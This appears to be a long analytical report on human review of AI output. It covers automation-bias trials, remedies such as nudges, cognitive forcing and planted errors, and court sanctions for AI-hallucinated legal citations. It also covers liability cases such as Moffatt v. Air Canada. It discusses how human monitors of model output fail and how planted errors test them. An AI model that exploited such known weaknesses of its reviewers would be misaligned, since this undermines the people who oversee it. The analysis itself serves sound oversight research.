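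The insurer's clerks resemble the analysts more than the radiologists. The model gives them finished prose with reasons, usually before they have looked at the claim, and checking it means opening another file. They will probably defer to the model too much on most letters. But a clerk who has handled flood claims for 20 years may rewrite correct drafts to match an old habit. The insurer should therefore count the good letters that clerks spoil as well as the errors they miss, and keep separate figures for new and experienced staff.

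## Whether training and design make reviewers better

Good training or design helps reviewers reject more wrong outputs without rejecting many more good ones. A trial that counts only the errors people catch can't show whether reviewers became better at judging outputs or just more suspicious of them.

Teaching people about AI's weaknesses is apparently not enough, since a 20-hour course did not stop the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues from following flawed advice. Standing disclaimers may not help either. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which they did not work, probably because the same sentence appears under every answer and so gives readers no reason to check any particular one.

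### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi and colleagues next tried a warning that changes from case to case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two nudges: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating with a coloured light for each recommendation.

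Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average rating set the light's colour. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the usual accuracy is 90% and the models give 95%, 95% and 60%, the average is 83% and the light is red, even though two of the three ratings are above 90%.

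Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight or nearly twice the estimate. The estimate averages over cases with flawed advice and cases with sound advice. If the nudge changed nothing when the advice was sound, it added about 15 points when the advice was flawed.

The split matters to the imaginary insurer because half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, compared with 2% of the insurer's letters. A nudge that added 20 points on wrong advice and subtracted 5 points on right advice would produce an average gain of 7.5 points in the trial, but an average loss of 4.5 points at the insurer, where 98% of the letters are right.

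The trial can't show which of the two cues helped. The light probably did more, since general warnings have done poorly, but that is a guess. The light's accuracy also depends on the models behind it, and GPT-5.1 was in effect rating its own advice. Models may also spot planted errors more easily than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a paper on AI review of scientific articles, reports that every system tested did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a model had inserted. If the models miss a real error and the light turns green, a physician might check less carefully than with no light.

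Even so, this is the most encouraging result for any remedy, because it comes from a randomised trial in which professionals reviewed a language model's written advice.

### Thinking first

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors stop and reason. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. It identified the right ingredient three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. In the forcing designs, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

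| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion and reasons shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| AI suggestion and reasons with forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on the meals where the AI was wrong, but people working without AI did much better on those meals. Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% where the AI was right. That drop could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing has the same problem as the hypothetical nudge and would do more harm than good in work where AI errors are rare.

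The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a simple delay. Forcing also seemed to help some people more than others. Among participants who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got the whole replacement right despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant.

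*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on a task closer to the insurer's. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of workplace writing and the draft it produced. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. Before giving their final verdict, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

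People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who asked "what if" accepted it most often. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise. The assumptions group had the highest overall accuracy in the raw figures, but fell below the no-exercise group after adjustment for participants' traits. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, which suggests that an organisation shouldn't choose a design by asking its staff which one they like.

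The most discouraging result for forcing comes from a randomised experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026. In it, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI that was not a language model, while the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

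One group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance, and in the last block they got 52% right, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The AI was wrong every time in that block, so physicians had to override it to be correct, which forming a view first should make easier. A physician whose own first answer was wrong may have taken the AI's agreement as confirmation, but this is speculation. The gap could also be partly chance, since an even split would put only 24 people in each group. More than a third of the physicians were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly.

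Forcing may work better when the first answer is based on solid evidence. A clerk who has looked up the appeal deadline and typed it in can compare it with the draft, whereas a clerk with only an impression may abandon it, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial often did. By recording first answers, the insurer could also measure how often clerks abandon a right answer after seeing a draft, and how often they correct a wrong one.

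### Explanations and evidence

In an experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), adding a written rationale to an AI's recommendation made people more likely to comply but did not improve their decisions, although many designers expect explanations to help reviewers catch more errors. The study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 evaluators make 3,002 decisions on 48 early-stage innovations. Some evaluators had no AI, some saw only its recommendation to pass or reject an idea, and others saw the same recommendation with the rationale.

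Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a later account of the experiment, that the AI's recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with explanations. The explanations reduced "productive overrides", in which a person rightly rejects a bad recommendation. They were most persuasive when the AI recommended rejecting an idea, so evaluators turned down more ideas that a panel of experts would have advanced.

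According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the consultancy Okoone, evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not they saw a rationale, compared with 54% for those who never saw its recommendations. If those figures are right, the rationales hardly changed how many recommendations people followed, but they did change which ones. The rationales still did harm, because people followed more of the AI's bad recommendations to reject.

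Explanations have worked better in other experiments. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people followed wrong advice less often when the task was hard to do alone and the explanation was easy to use. They followed it more often when the explanation was hard to understand, and less often when they could earn a bonus for accuracy. The paper concludes that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice", in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

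The two sets of results are compatible. An explanation can make checking easier by showing a reader where to look, or make it seem unnecessary by giving reasons to believe the answer. An insurance clerk can check a rationale against the policy, which either covers flood damage or doesn't, but someone judging an untested innovation has little to check it against.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use evidence alongside explanations. Each of 208 participants saw a language model's verdicts on eight factual claims and could open the two documents behind each verdict. Participants rated the documents as the most useful information whether the model was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the screen also showed a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. Every participant could open the documents,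 so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved accuracy.

In a pilot for the same experiment, participants had no time limit and had to say whether each claim was true. They often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted people to engage with the AI, so they set a five-minute limit and asked participants to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. An insurer that gives its clerks three minutes and an "approve" button may unintentionally steer them toward using the AI in the same way.

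Links to sources are weak evidence because most people don't follow them. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which participants clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. The insurer could instead show the relevant policy clause beside each statement in the draft. If that cut the average reading time from three minutes to two, it would save €3,333 a day, and review would break even at a loss of about €56 per error instead of €83. The software should also let clerks open the whole policy, since a model that has misread the claim may show the wrong clause.

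### Planted errors

Duolingo, the language-learning company, has tested reviewers during their ordinary work. Software for its online English exam flags people whose typing rhythm suggests that they are copying text, and human proctors then check the video. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, attached fake alerts to 170 past sessions with no sign of cheating and mixed them into the proctors' queue. The proctors rejected only half of the fake alerts. Ortmann Lee (2026) adds in a talk, *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, that these proctors consistently scored above 90% on the company's routine accuracy measures, which evidently did not reveal the problem.

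The company then rewrote its instructions so that proctors could no longer cite "irregular typing patterns" and had to find suspicious behaviour in the video before upholding an alert. The software had already judged typing patterns, so a proctor who relied on them was counting the same evidence twice. On another 170 sessions, proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts.

They also rejected 13% of the genuine alerts, up from 9%. If 20 of every 100 alerts were false, proctors following the new rules would reject about four more false alerts and three more genuine ones. Some of the extra rejections of genuine alerts may have been right, since "genuine" here means only that the software raised the alert itself. The two rounds were months apart and used different sessions, so something other than the instructions may explain part of the improvement.

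The fake alerts also showed that detection rates differed between groups of test takers, which an average would hide. In the first round, proctors rejected 68% of fake alerts about Western test takers and 18% of those about Chinese test takers. In the second round, the figures were 87% and 71%. These groups contained only 17 to 30 people each, but the first-round gap of 50 points is hard to dismiss. An insurer should likewise compare its clerks' detection rates for different groups of customers.

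Duolingo's software analyses keystrokes and is not a language model, but the method is easy to apply to letters. Suppose the insurer plants 40 errors among the day's drafts and its clerks catch 20. The estimated detection rate is 50%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40), or about 15 points either way, so the true rate could be from about 35% to 65%. With 200 wrong letters a day, the clerks would miss between 70 and 130, and the loss at which review breaks even could be from €77 to €143 per error. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take nearly 400 planted errors, but 40 are enough to show that the clerks fall short of the 75% the directors need. The formula assumes that every error has the same chance of being caught, so the true uncertainty is larger if some clerks are much more careful than others.

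Errors that resemble real ones are harder to plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, ten in each. The first errors were so basic that the models did too well for the test to be useful. Making harder ones required inserting mistakes and also deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

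The insurer's best source of realistic errors is the mistakes it has already found through complaints and second readings. The planted errors should include omissions. The insurer should also record how many correct letters the clerks change, because planted errors can't show that. The software must stop every letter with a planted error from going out, even if a clerk approves it.

Planted errors may improve reviewers' attention as well as measure it. Airport scanners show security staff fake images of weapons for both purposes. Planted errors could also help clerks reviewing model outputs, since they make errors less rare, but the evidence comes from people searching images.

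### Rest, practice and second readers

Workload limits and rotation also come from aviation, where rules restrict pilots' duty hours and air traffic controllers take regular breaks from their screens. The closest evidence on people reviewing a language model's work is Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, which suggests that rest alone would help reviewers catch only a small part of the errors they miss. Rotation costs little if clerks spend the same hours on other useful work, so an insurer could reasonably try it and track the detection rate.

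Unaided practice is a remedy for loss of skill, and the main evidence that such loss occurs is still the Polish colonoscopy study. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports that some experts attribute part of the decline in that study to fatigue, as the total number of procedures had risen. If they are right, a lighter workload would have helped those doctors more than practice. Having clerks write some letters themselves is a sensible precaution, particularly for new staff, but it is not a reliable way to raise the detection rate.

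Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If two of the insurer's clerks each caught 60% of the errors independently, together they would catch 84%, and the insurer would miss 32 wrong letters a day instead of 80. But the clerks are unlikely to be fully independent, because the second will often miss the same errors that the first couldn't see in three minutes. If the second clerk caught only a fifth of what the first had missed, the insurer would still miss 64 wrong letters a day. The second clerk should at least not know that a colleague has approved the letter.

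### What each remedy has to achieve

The table shows what the remedies would cost the insurer, at €20 an hour and a loss of €200 per error. It assumes that answering first adds three minutes to each letter and subtracts the reading time clerks save when they write letters themselves.

| Remedy | Extra cost per day | Extra errors it must stop to pay for itself | Tests with language-model output |
|---|---|---|---|
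| Traffic light from other models | Small | A few | One trial, with a gain |
| Policy clause beside each statement | May save time | None, if it does | People value evidence; effect on detection unclear |
| 40 planted errors | €40, plus preparation | One or more | Used mainly to test AI reviewers |
| Clerks write 5% of letters | About €1,200 | 6 | Mixed results on skill, not on review |
| Five minutes per letter instead of three | €6,667 | 34 | Indirect evidence only |
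| Clerk answers before seeing the draft | €10,000 | 50 | One experiment, with no clear gain |
| Second reader for every letter | €10,000 | 50 | Borrowed from medicine |

Adding a second reader for every letter fails this test even under the most favourable assumption, that the two clerks are fully independent, because it would stop only 48 more errors. Having clerks answer first would have to raise the detection rate by 25 points to pass, more than the 19-point gain that Buçinca and colleagues found when their AI was wrong. Both remedies could still be worthwhile for the few letters in which an error would do serious harm, such as refusals of medical treatment. Longer reading would need to raise detection by 17 points, which is possible if clerks spend the extra time checking the claim file but unlikely if they only reread the draft.

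The traffic light has the best evidence behind it, and the insurer could try it cheaply as long as it also measured the effect on good letters. The next most promising change is to require clerks to find support in the claim file before they approve a letter, because Duolingo's proctors improved under a similar rule. Written arguments for why a draft is right cost almost nothing to add, but the insurer should leave them out unless its own tests show they help.

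All of these remedies become worse value as the model improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon suggesting that more reliable AI can make it more expensive to motivate people to oversee it well. Suppose that reading carefully takes a clerk an extra minute, worth €0.33, and raises the chance of catching an error from 30% to 60%. If 2% of letters are wrong, the insurer would have to pay a bonus of about €56 per caught error to make the clerk's effort worthwhile. If 0.2% are wrong, the bonus would have to be about €560. The insurer can get round this by planting errors, because it can pay bonuses for catching those too and choose how often they appear.

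## When the person who signs is held responsible

Besides paying clerks a bonus for the errors they catch, an organisation can hold reviewers responsible for the errors they miss. This rule is most developed in law, because a lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for its contents.

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes anyone who signs or files a document certify that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments are based on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. According to the *Sanctions Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, judges apply an objective standard based on what was reasonable at the time of signing. A lawyer can therefore break the rule despite honestly believing that every cited case was real. A lawyer can also break it without having written the filing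 or known that a colleague had used AI.

### From Mata to Ayinde

The first well-known case involving a language model was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline in New York. One lawyer did the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases it cited. At least six of those cases did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions. When the airline and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers defended them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

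Judge Kevin Castel ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He penalized them for refusing to correct the error as well as for making it. Rule 11 needed no new wording to cover AI because, as Castel put it, "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

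The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applied lawyers' existing duties, including competence, confidentiality and honesty towards the court, to generative AI. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes the opinion's statement that the level of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". This resembles the staged approach to review, in which a tool with a good record needs less checking. But the opinion is only advisory, and judges have left little room for lighter checking of citations. The Mississippi court, quoting an earlier judgment, described the Rule 11 duty as "absolute".

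The High Court of England and Wales reached a similar conclusion in *Ayinde* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a junior barrister cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor relied on research that the client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court ruled that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even if somebody else did the research, just as they must check a trainee's work.

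The court thought the barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because she was so junior. It also questioned how others had trained and supervised her and assigned her work. It referred her to her regulator and called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures.

### Drafters and local counsel

The Mississippi order, from June 2026, is unusual because lawyers on both sides had cited invented cases. The dispute was between a lawyer and the City of Aberdeen over unpaid fees. The judge could not find six of the cases cited, four in the city's filings and two in the other side's. All four lawyers said they learned of the problem from the court, so neither side had noticed the other's invented cases.

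Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who drafted the filings and a Mississippi lawyer, known as local counsel, who sponsored the drafter's appearance. Under the court's rules, local counsel remain responsible for how the case is conducted. One drafter had used an AI drafting program. The other had used a research tool that she first said did not cover Mississippi law, and she had ignored her firm's policy of checking its output. The judge found that both drafters had acted in bad faith, fined them $2,500 and $3,500, and barred them from the court for two years.

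The two local lawyers had not used AI, and the judge found them negligent but not dishonest. Each had to pay $1,000 and leave the case. The judge also referred all four lawyers for disciplinary proceedings. Their clients, who had done nothing wrong, lost their whole legal teams and had 60 days to find new ones.

The city's drafter pointed out that the statements of law in her filings were correct even though the cases were not. The judge gave her no credit for this, quoting another court that had called such an outcome a "stroke of pure luck". Rule 11 penalises the failure to check, whether or not it does any damage. By the same reasoning, a clerk at the imaginary insurer who approves a letter unread has failed as a reviewer even if the letter is right.

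Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over invented authorities in a brief, but imposed sanctions of $3,000 on only two of them. The third, local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. In Oregon, by contrast, local counsel had to pay 15% of the other side's costs and fees in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog.

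| Court | Local counsel's part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Received the brief at the last minute | In breach, but no fine |
| Mississippi, for the plaintiff | Discussed the drafts but did not check the citations | $1,000 and removal from the case |
| Mississippi, for the city | Let the drafter add his signature to filings he had not read | $1,000 and removal from the case |
| Oregon | Sponsored the out-of-state lawyer | $14,205.66 |

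These lawyers were in broadly similar positions, yet their penalties ranged from nothing to more than $14,000. The Oregon figure is a share of the opponents' legal bill, so it depends on what their lawyers charged as well as on the signatory's fault. In Mississippi, the lawyer who had discussed every draft, and later audited all her side's filings, paid the same as the one who had read nothing. But no drafter who relied on AI without checking was treated more leniently than a co-signatory who trusted the drafter. Signing second is becoming riskier, though. More courts are "coming down on 'non-offending counsel'", according to a June 2026 ABA Journal headline quoted by Currier (2026).

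Lawyers also delegate the checking. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the lawyer who signed the filing blamed an invented quotation and other errors on a paralegal's review. Will answered that a lawyer cannot fulfill the duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". A first attempt to correct the errors had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases.

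Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and he filed the brief without checking it again. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself but did not penalize the firm, which had a review policy and had trained its staff. A lawyer can therefore share blame with a co-signatory but cannot pass it to an assistant.

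### Invented witnesses and unapologetic lawyers

A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its facts as well as its law. In September 2026, New Mexico's Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 and held him in contempt over his brief in a murder appeal. The brief contained police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up. According to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, the lawyer had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials and expected "a bulletproof summary".

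An invented witness is harder to catch than an invented case. Anyone with access to a legal database can check in a minute or two whether a case exists, but a lawyer has to go back to the trial record to check testimony. A lawyer who takes over a case on appeal may not have been at the trial, and would then lack the first-hand memory that helped clinicians correct their AI-drafted notes. The possible harm is also greater, because this client was appealing against a life sentence.

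When the lawyer said he had not understood how much AI could hallucinate, one of the justices asked him whether he watched the news. The federal appeals court that covers Mississippi has likewise ruled that ignorance of the risk is no longer an excuse, if it ever was one. That seems fair for lawyers, who have had warnings since 2023, but it would be harsh on a new clerk whose employer had presented the software as reliable.

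How a lawyer responds when the errors are discovered also affects the penalty. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida state appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and concluded that the seriousness of the error sets the baseline, while candour, delay, concealment and attempts to shift blame often determine how severe the consequences become.

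Vaquill's reading of several orders supports this. In one, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and suggested that they might have received a lighter penalty if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the filing. Leniency for early disclosure is sensible because an error that a lawyer reports early does less damage. An employer could likewise treat a clerk who reports a mistaken approval more leniently than one who hides it.

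### Whether accountability makes people check

The argument for holding the signatory responsible is that it gives one person a clear duty and a reason to carry it out. If several people have handled a document and each assumes that another has checked it, perhaps nobody has. A named signatory cannot safely make that assumption. The signatory is also often the last person who can stop the document, and usually knows more about the case than the language model's supplier does.

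In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether holding people accountable reduces automation bias. Students carried out a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong advice or failed to report a problem. Those held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than those who were not, making fewer omission and commission errors.

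This supports the rule, but the benefit came from accountability for accuracy or for the work as a whole. An insurer that judges its clerks by letters per hour holds them accountable for speed. The participants were also students in a short experiment who knew that someone would look at their performance, whereas a lawyer who signs an unchecked brief may expect that nobody will notice.

Professionals may respond differently too. In an earlier study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling pilots they were accountable made no difference. But pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Perhaps the instruction added little to the responsibility professionals already feel. If so, a penalty may have the most effect on reviewers who don't yet feel responsible for the output.

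A simple calculation shows how weak a fine can be as an incentive. If the signatory cares only about the fine, checking a filing is worth the trouble when

q × g × S > c,

where q is the chance that an unchecked filing contains an invented citation, g the chance that somebody notices, S the penalty and c the cost of checking. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among US cases in which a lawyer had to pay, counting awards of the other side's fees. Suppose that q is 5%, g is 50% and an hour of checking costs $300. The expected penalty is then $75, a quarter of the cost of the check. The penalty would have to reach $12,000 before checking paid for itself, so the $14,205.66 in Oregon would be enough and the $1,000 in Mississippi would not.

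All these figures except the median are invented. Lawyers also have more to lose than the fine, since a suspension can cost months of income and clients can read the order. Most lawyers would also not want to mislead a court. The calculation suggests that most of the deterrence comes from the threat to a lawyer's licence and reputation. The insurer's clerks have no licence to lose, so a small deduction from their pay would deter them less than the lawyers' rule deters lawyers.

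Penalties can also make reviewers too cautious. If clerks are held responsible only for the errors they miss, they can protect themselves by rewriting or rejecting any letter that looks slightly odd, including many good ones. Courts don't face this problem with citations, because a lawyer can easily check whether a case exists.

### Whether sanctions have slowed the cases

If sanctions deter, the number of cases should eventually fall. Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) profiled him in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* on 23 November. There were 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by that date. At that pace, the fourth quarter would total about 200.

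Delays in recording may explain part of this fall. In early April, according to an NPR report quoted by Currier (2026), the database held just over 1,200 cases. The November figures imply that about 1,400 cases date from before April, so Charlotin seems to have added roughly 200 of them later. The most recent quarters will probably grow too, but the fourth quarter would need a great many late additions to reach the level of the first.

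Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, not sanctions. The evidence for that explanation is also mixed. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its legal citations, a significant regression after earlier progress. Tools for lawyers that look up each case may do better than the model alone.

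The database also mixes people whom sanctions affect differently. Of its 1,492 American cases in October, Vaquill counted 885 brought by people representing themselves, who can lose their case or pay costs but have no law licence at risk. American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and to 361 by 12 October 2026, despite three years of publicity about *Mata*. Lawyers' use of AI has also grown quickly. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work, up from 80% a year before. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain no errors, or contain errors that went unnoticed, so it is unclear whether the average lawyer has become more careful.

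British figures show no decline so far. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker of confirmed and suspected UK cases listed 76 in early September 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). A narrower search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, described in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales that year. More than a year after *Ayinde*, a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). The reference apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, so she may not have set out to use AI.

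One of the Mississippi drafters is the clearest example of failed deterrence. At a hearing in January 2026, she had to explain herself in person to a federal judge, and she apologised. In March, before she had received any penalty, she filed two more documents with invented cases and statutes, this time in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

Courts also differ on whether to punish at all. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that responded to false citations with a reminder to "exercise care and diligence", over the objection of a judge who wanted sanctions. A lawyer can't easily predict from that decision and the Oregon one how a court will respond to an unchecked brief.

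A better test of deterrence would compare quarterly case counts for lawyers and for people representing themselves. Both groups have access to improving models, but only lawyers face professional discipline. If lawyers' cases fell faster, sanctions would be a likely reason, although lawyers also buy better tools. Until someone makes that comparison, the record doesn't show whether sanctions have an effect.

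### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to individual responsibility is that it can punish someone who had little control over what went wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples to absorb the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas in Elish's account the nearest human operator protects the technological system by taking the blame for its failure.

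One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only them leaves out the design and training that had put them in that position. Bainbridge had warned of a similar problem for operators in industrial plants.

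Punishing a reviewer of language-model output cannot prevent the next error if the reviewer could not reasonably have found the first one with the time and evidence available, had no practical way to refuse or delay the output, and was working with a system, workload and deadline that somebody else chose. It may also hide the cause from the people who could prevent another one.

Most lawyers who cite invented cases meet none of these conditions, because they could have looked the cases up or declined to file, and they usually chose the tool themselves. Local counsel who receive a brief an hour before the deadline come closer to meeting them, as does the junior barrister in *Ayinde*, whose work and training depended on other people. A clinician who signs a note containing an interpreter's error meets the first condition fully.

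The insurer's clerks may meet all three. On the earlier assumptions, 100 of the day's 200 wrong letters contain errors that no clerk could find in three minutes. Reading everything takes about 80 clerks, so each would approve more than one of these letters a day on average. If the insurer disciplined clerks for every wrong letter they approved, it would punish even the most careful of them for its own decision to allow three minutes. But it could fairly hold them responsible for missing a wrong deadline that they would have seen by opening the claim file.

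Defenders of the rule reply that professionals can refuse to sign. Nobody forced the Mississippi lawyers to sign filings they had not checked, and the rule is useful because it gives lawyers a reason to refuse. If enough of them do, the people who send last-minute drafts will have to send them earlier. This is a good reply for someone with an independent licence and other clients. But even a lawyer in that position who refuses to sign an hour before a filing is due has to ask the court for more time or let the client miss the deadline.

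The reply is much weaker for an employee with an hourly target. For it to hold for the clerks, the insurer would have to let them send a letter back for a slower check, count that as completed work, and have someone available to do the checking. What happens to the clerks who refuse most often will show whether they can really refuse.

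## When the organisation or the supplier is held responsible

A chatbot's reply has no named human author, so a customer it misleads usually has to turn to the company that runs it. The best-known ruling on such a dispute is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim over the price of two flights.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares the same day. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply also linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt flew to Toronto and back, applied for the refund and corresponded with the airline for nearly three months. In February 2023 an employee conceded that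 the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

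To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had made it carelessly, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. Rivers found all five and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages are $20 too low because the decision contains two $10 arithmetic errors, which a reader would notice only by redoing the addition. The ticket prices it lists give a difference of $670.88.

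No employee seems to have been at fault. Nobody at the airline saw the reply before Moffatt did. The employee Moffatt telephoned that day gave an approximate fare, and there was no evidence that they discussed claiming the fare later. The employee who handled the complaint admitted the error and said the airline had noted it to update the chatbot. Moffatt did not have to find out who had decided to launch the chatbot or who should have checked its answers against the fare rules. This helps customers a great deal, because they cannot see how a company divides its work.

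The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Rivers also did not decide whether suitable contract terms could have protected Air Canada, because the airline relied on its terms but never produced them. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have used a language model, but the reasoning would be the same if it had.

### Errors that outsiders found

Organisations also answer for work their staff produce with AI. Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a report for the government on the system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that the report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a quotation that was not in the court judgment it cited. Apparently neither Deloitte nor the department that received the report had looked up all the references before a welfare academic noticed the errors and contacted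 a journalist. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that a deputy secretary forwarded the journalist's questions to Deloitte and asked for an answer the same day.

Deloitte apologised to the head of the department in October 2025 (Deloitte, 2025). According to CFO Dive, the firm refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, so the government paid more than three-quarters of the price.

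Even a partial refund can make checking worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that a report has 150 references, that checking each takes five minutes, and that a consultant's time costs A$500 an hour. The check costs A$6,250. If an error exposed by an outsider would lead to a refund of A$97,000, the check is worthwhile when it prevents a risk of more than about 6%. Most firms would probably consider the damage to their reputation more costly than the refund.

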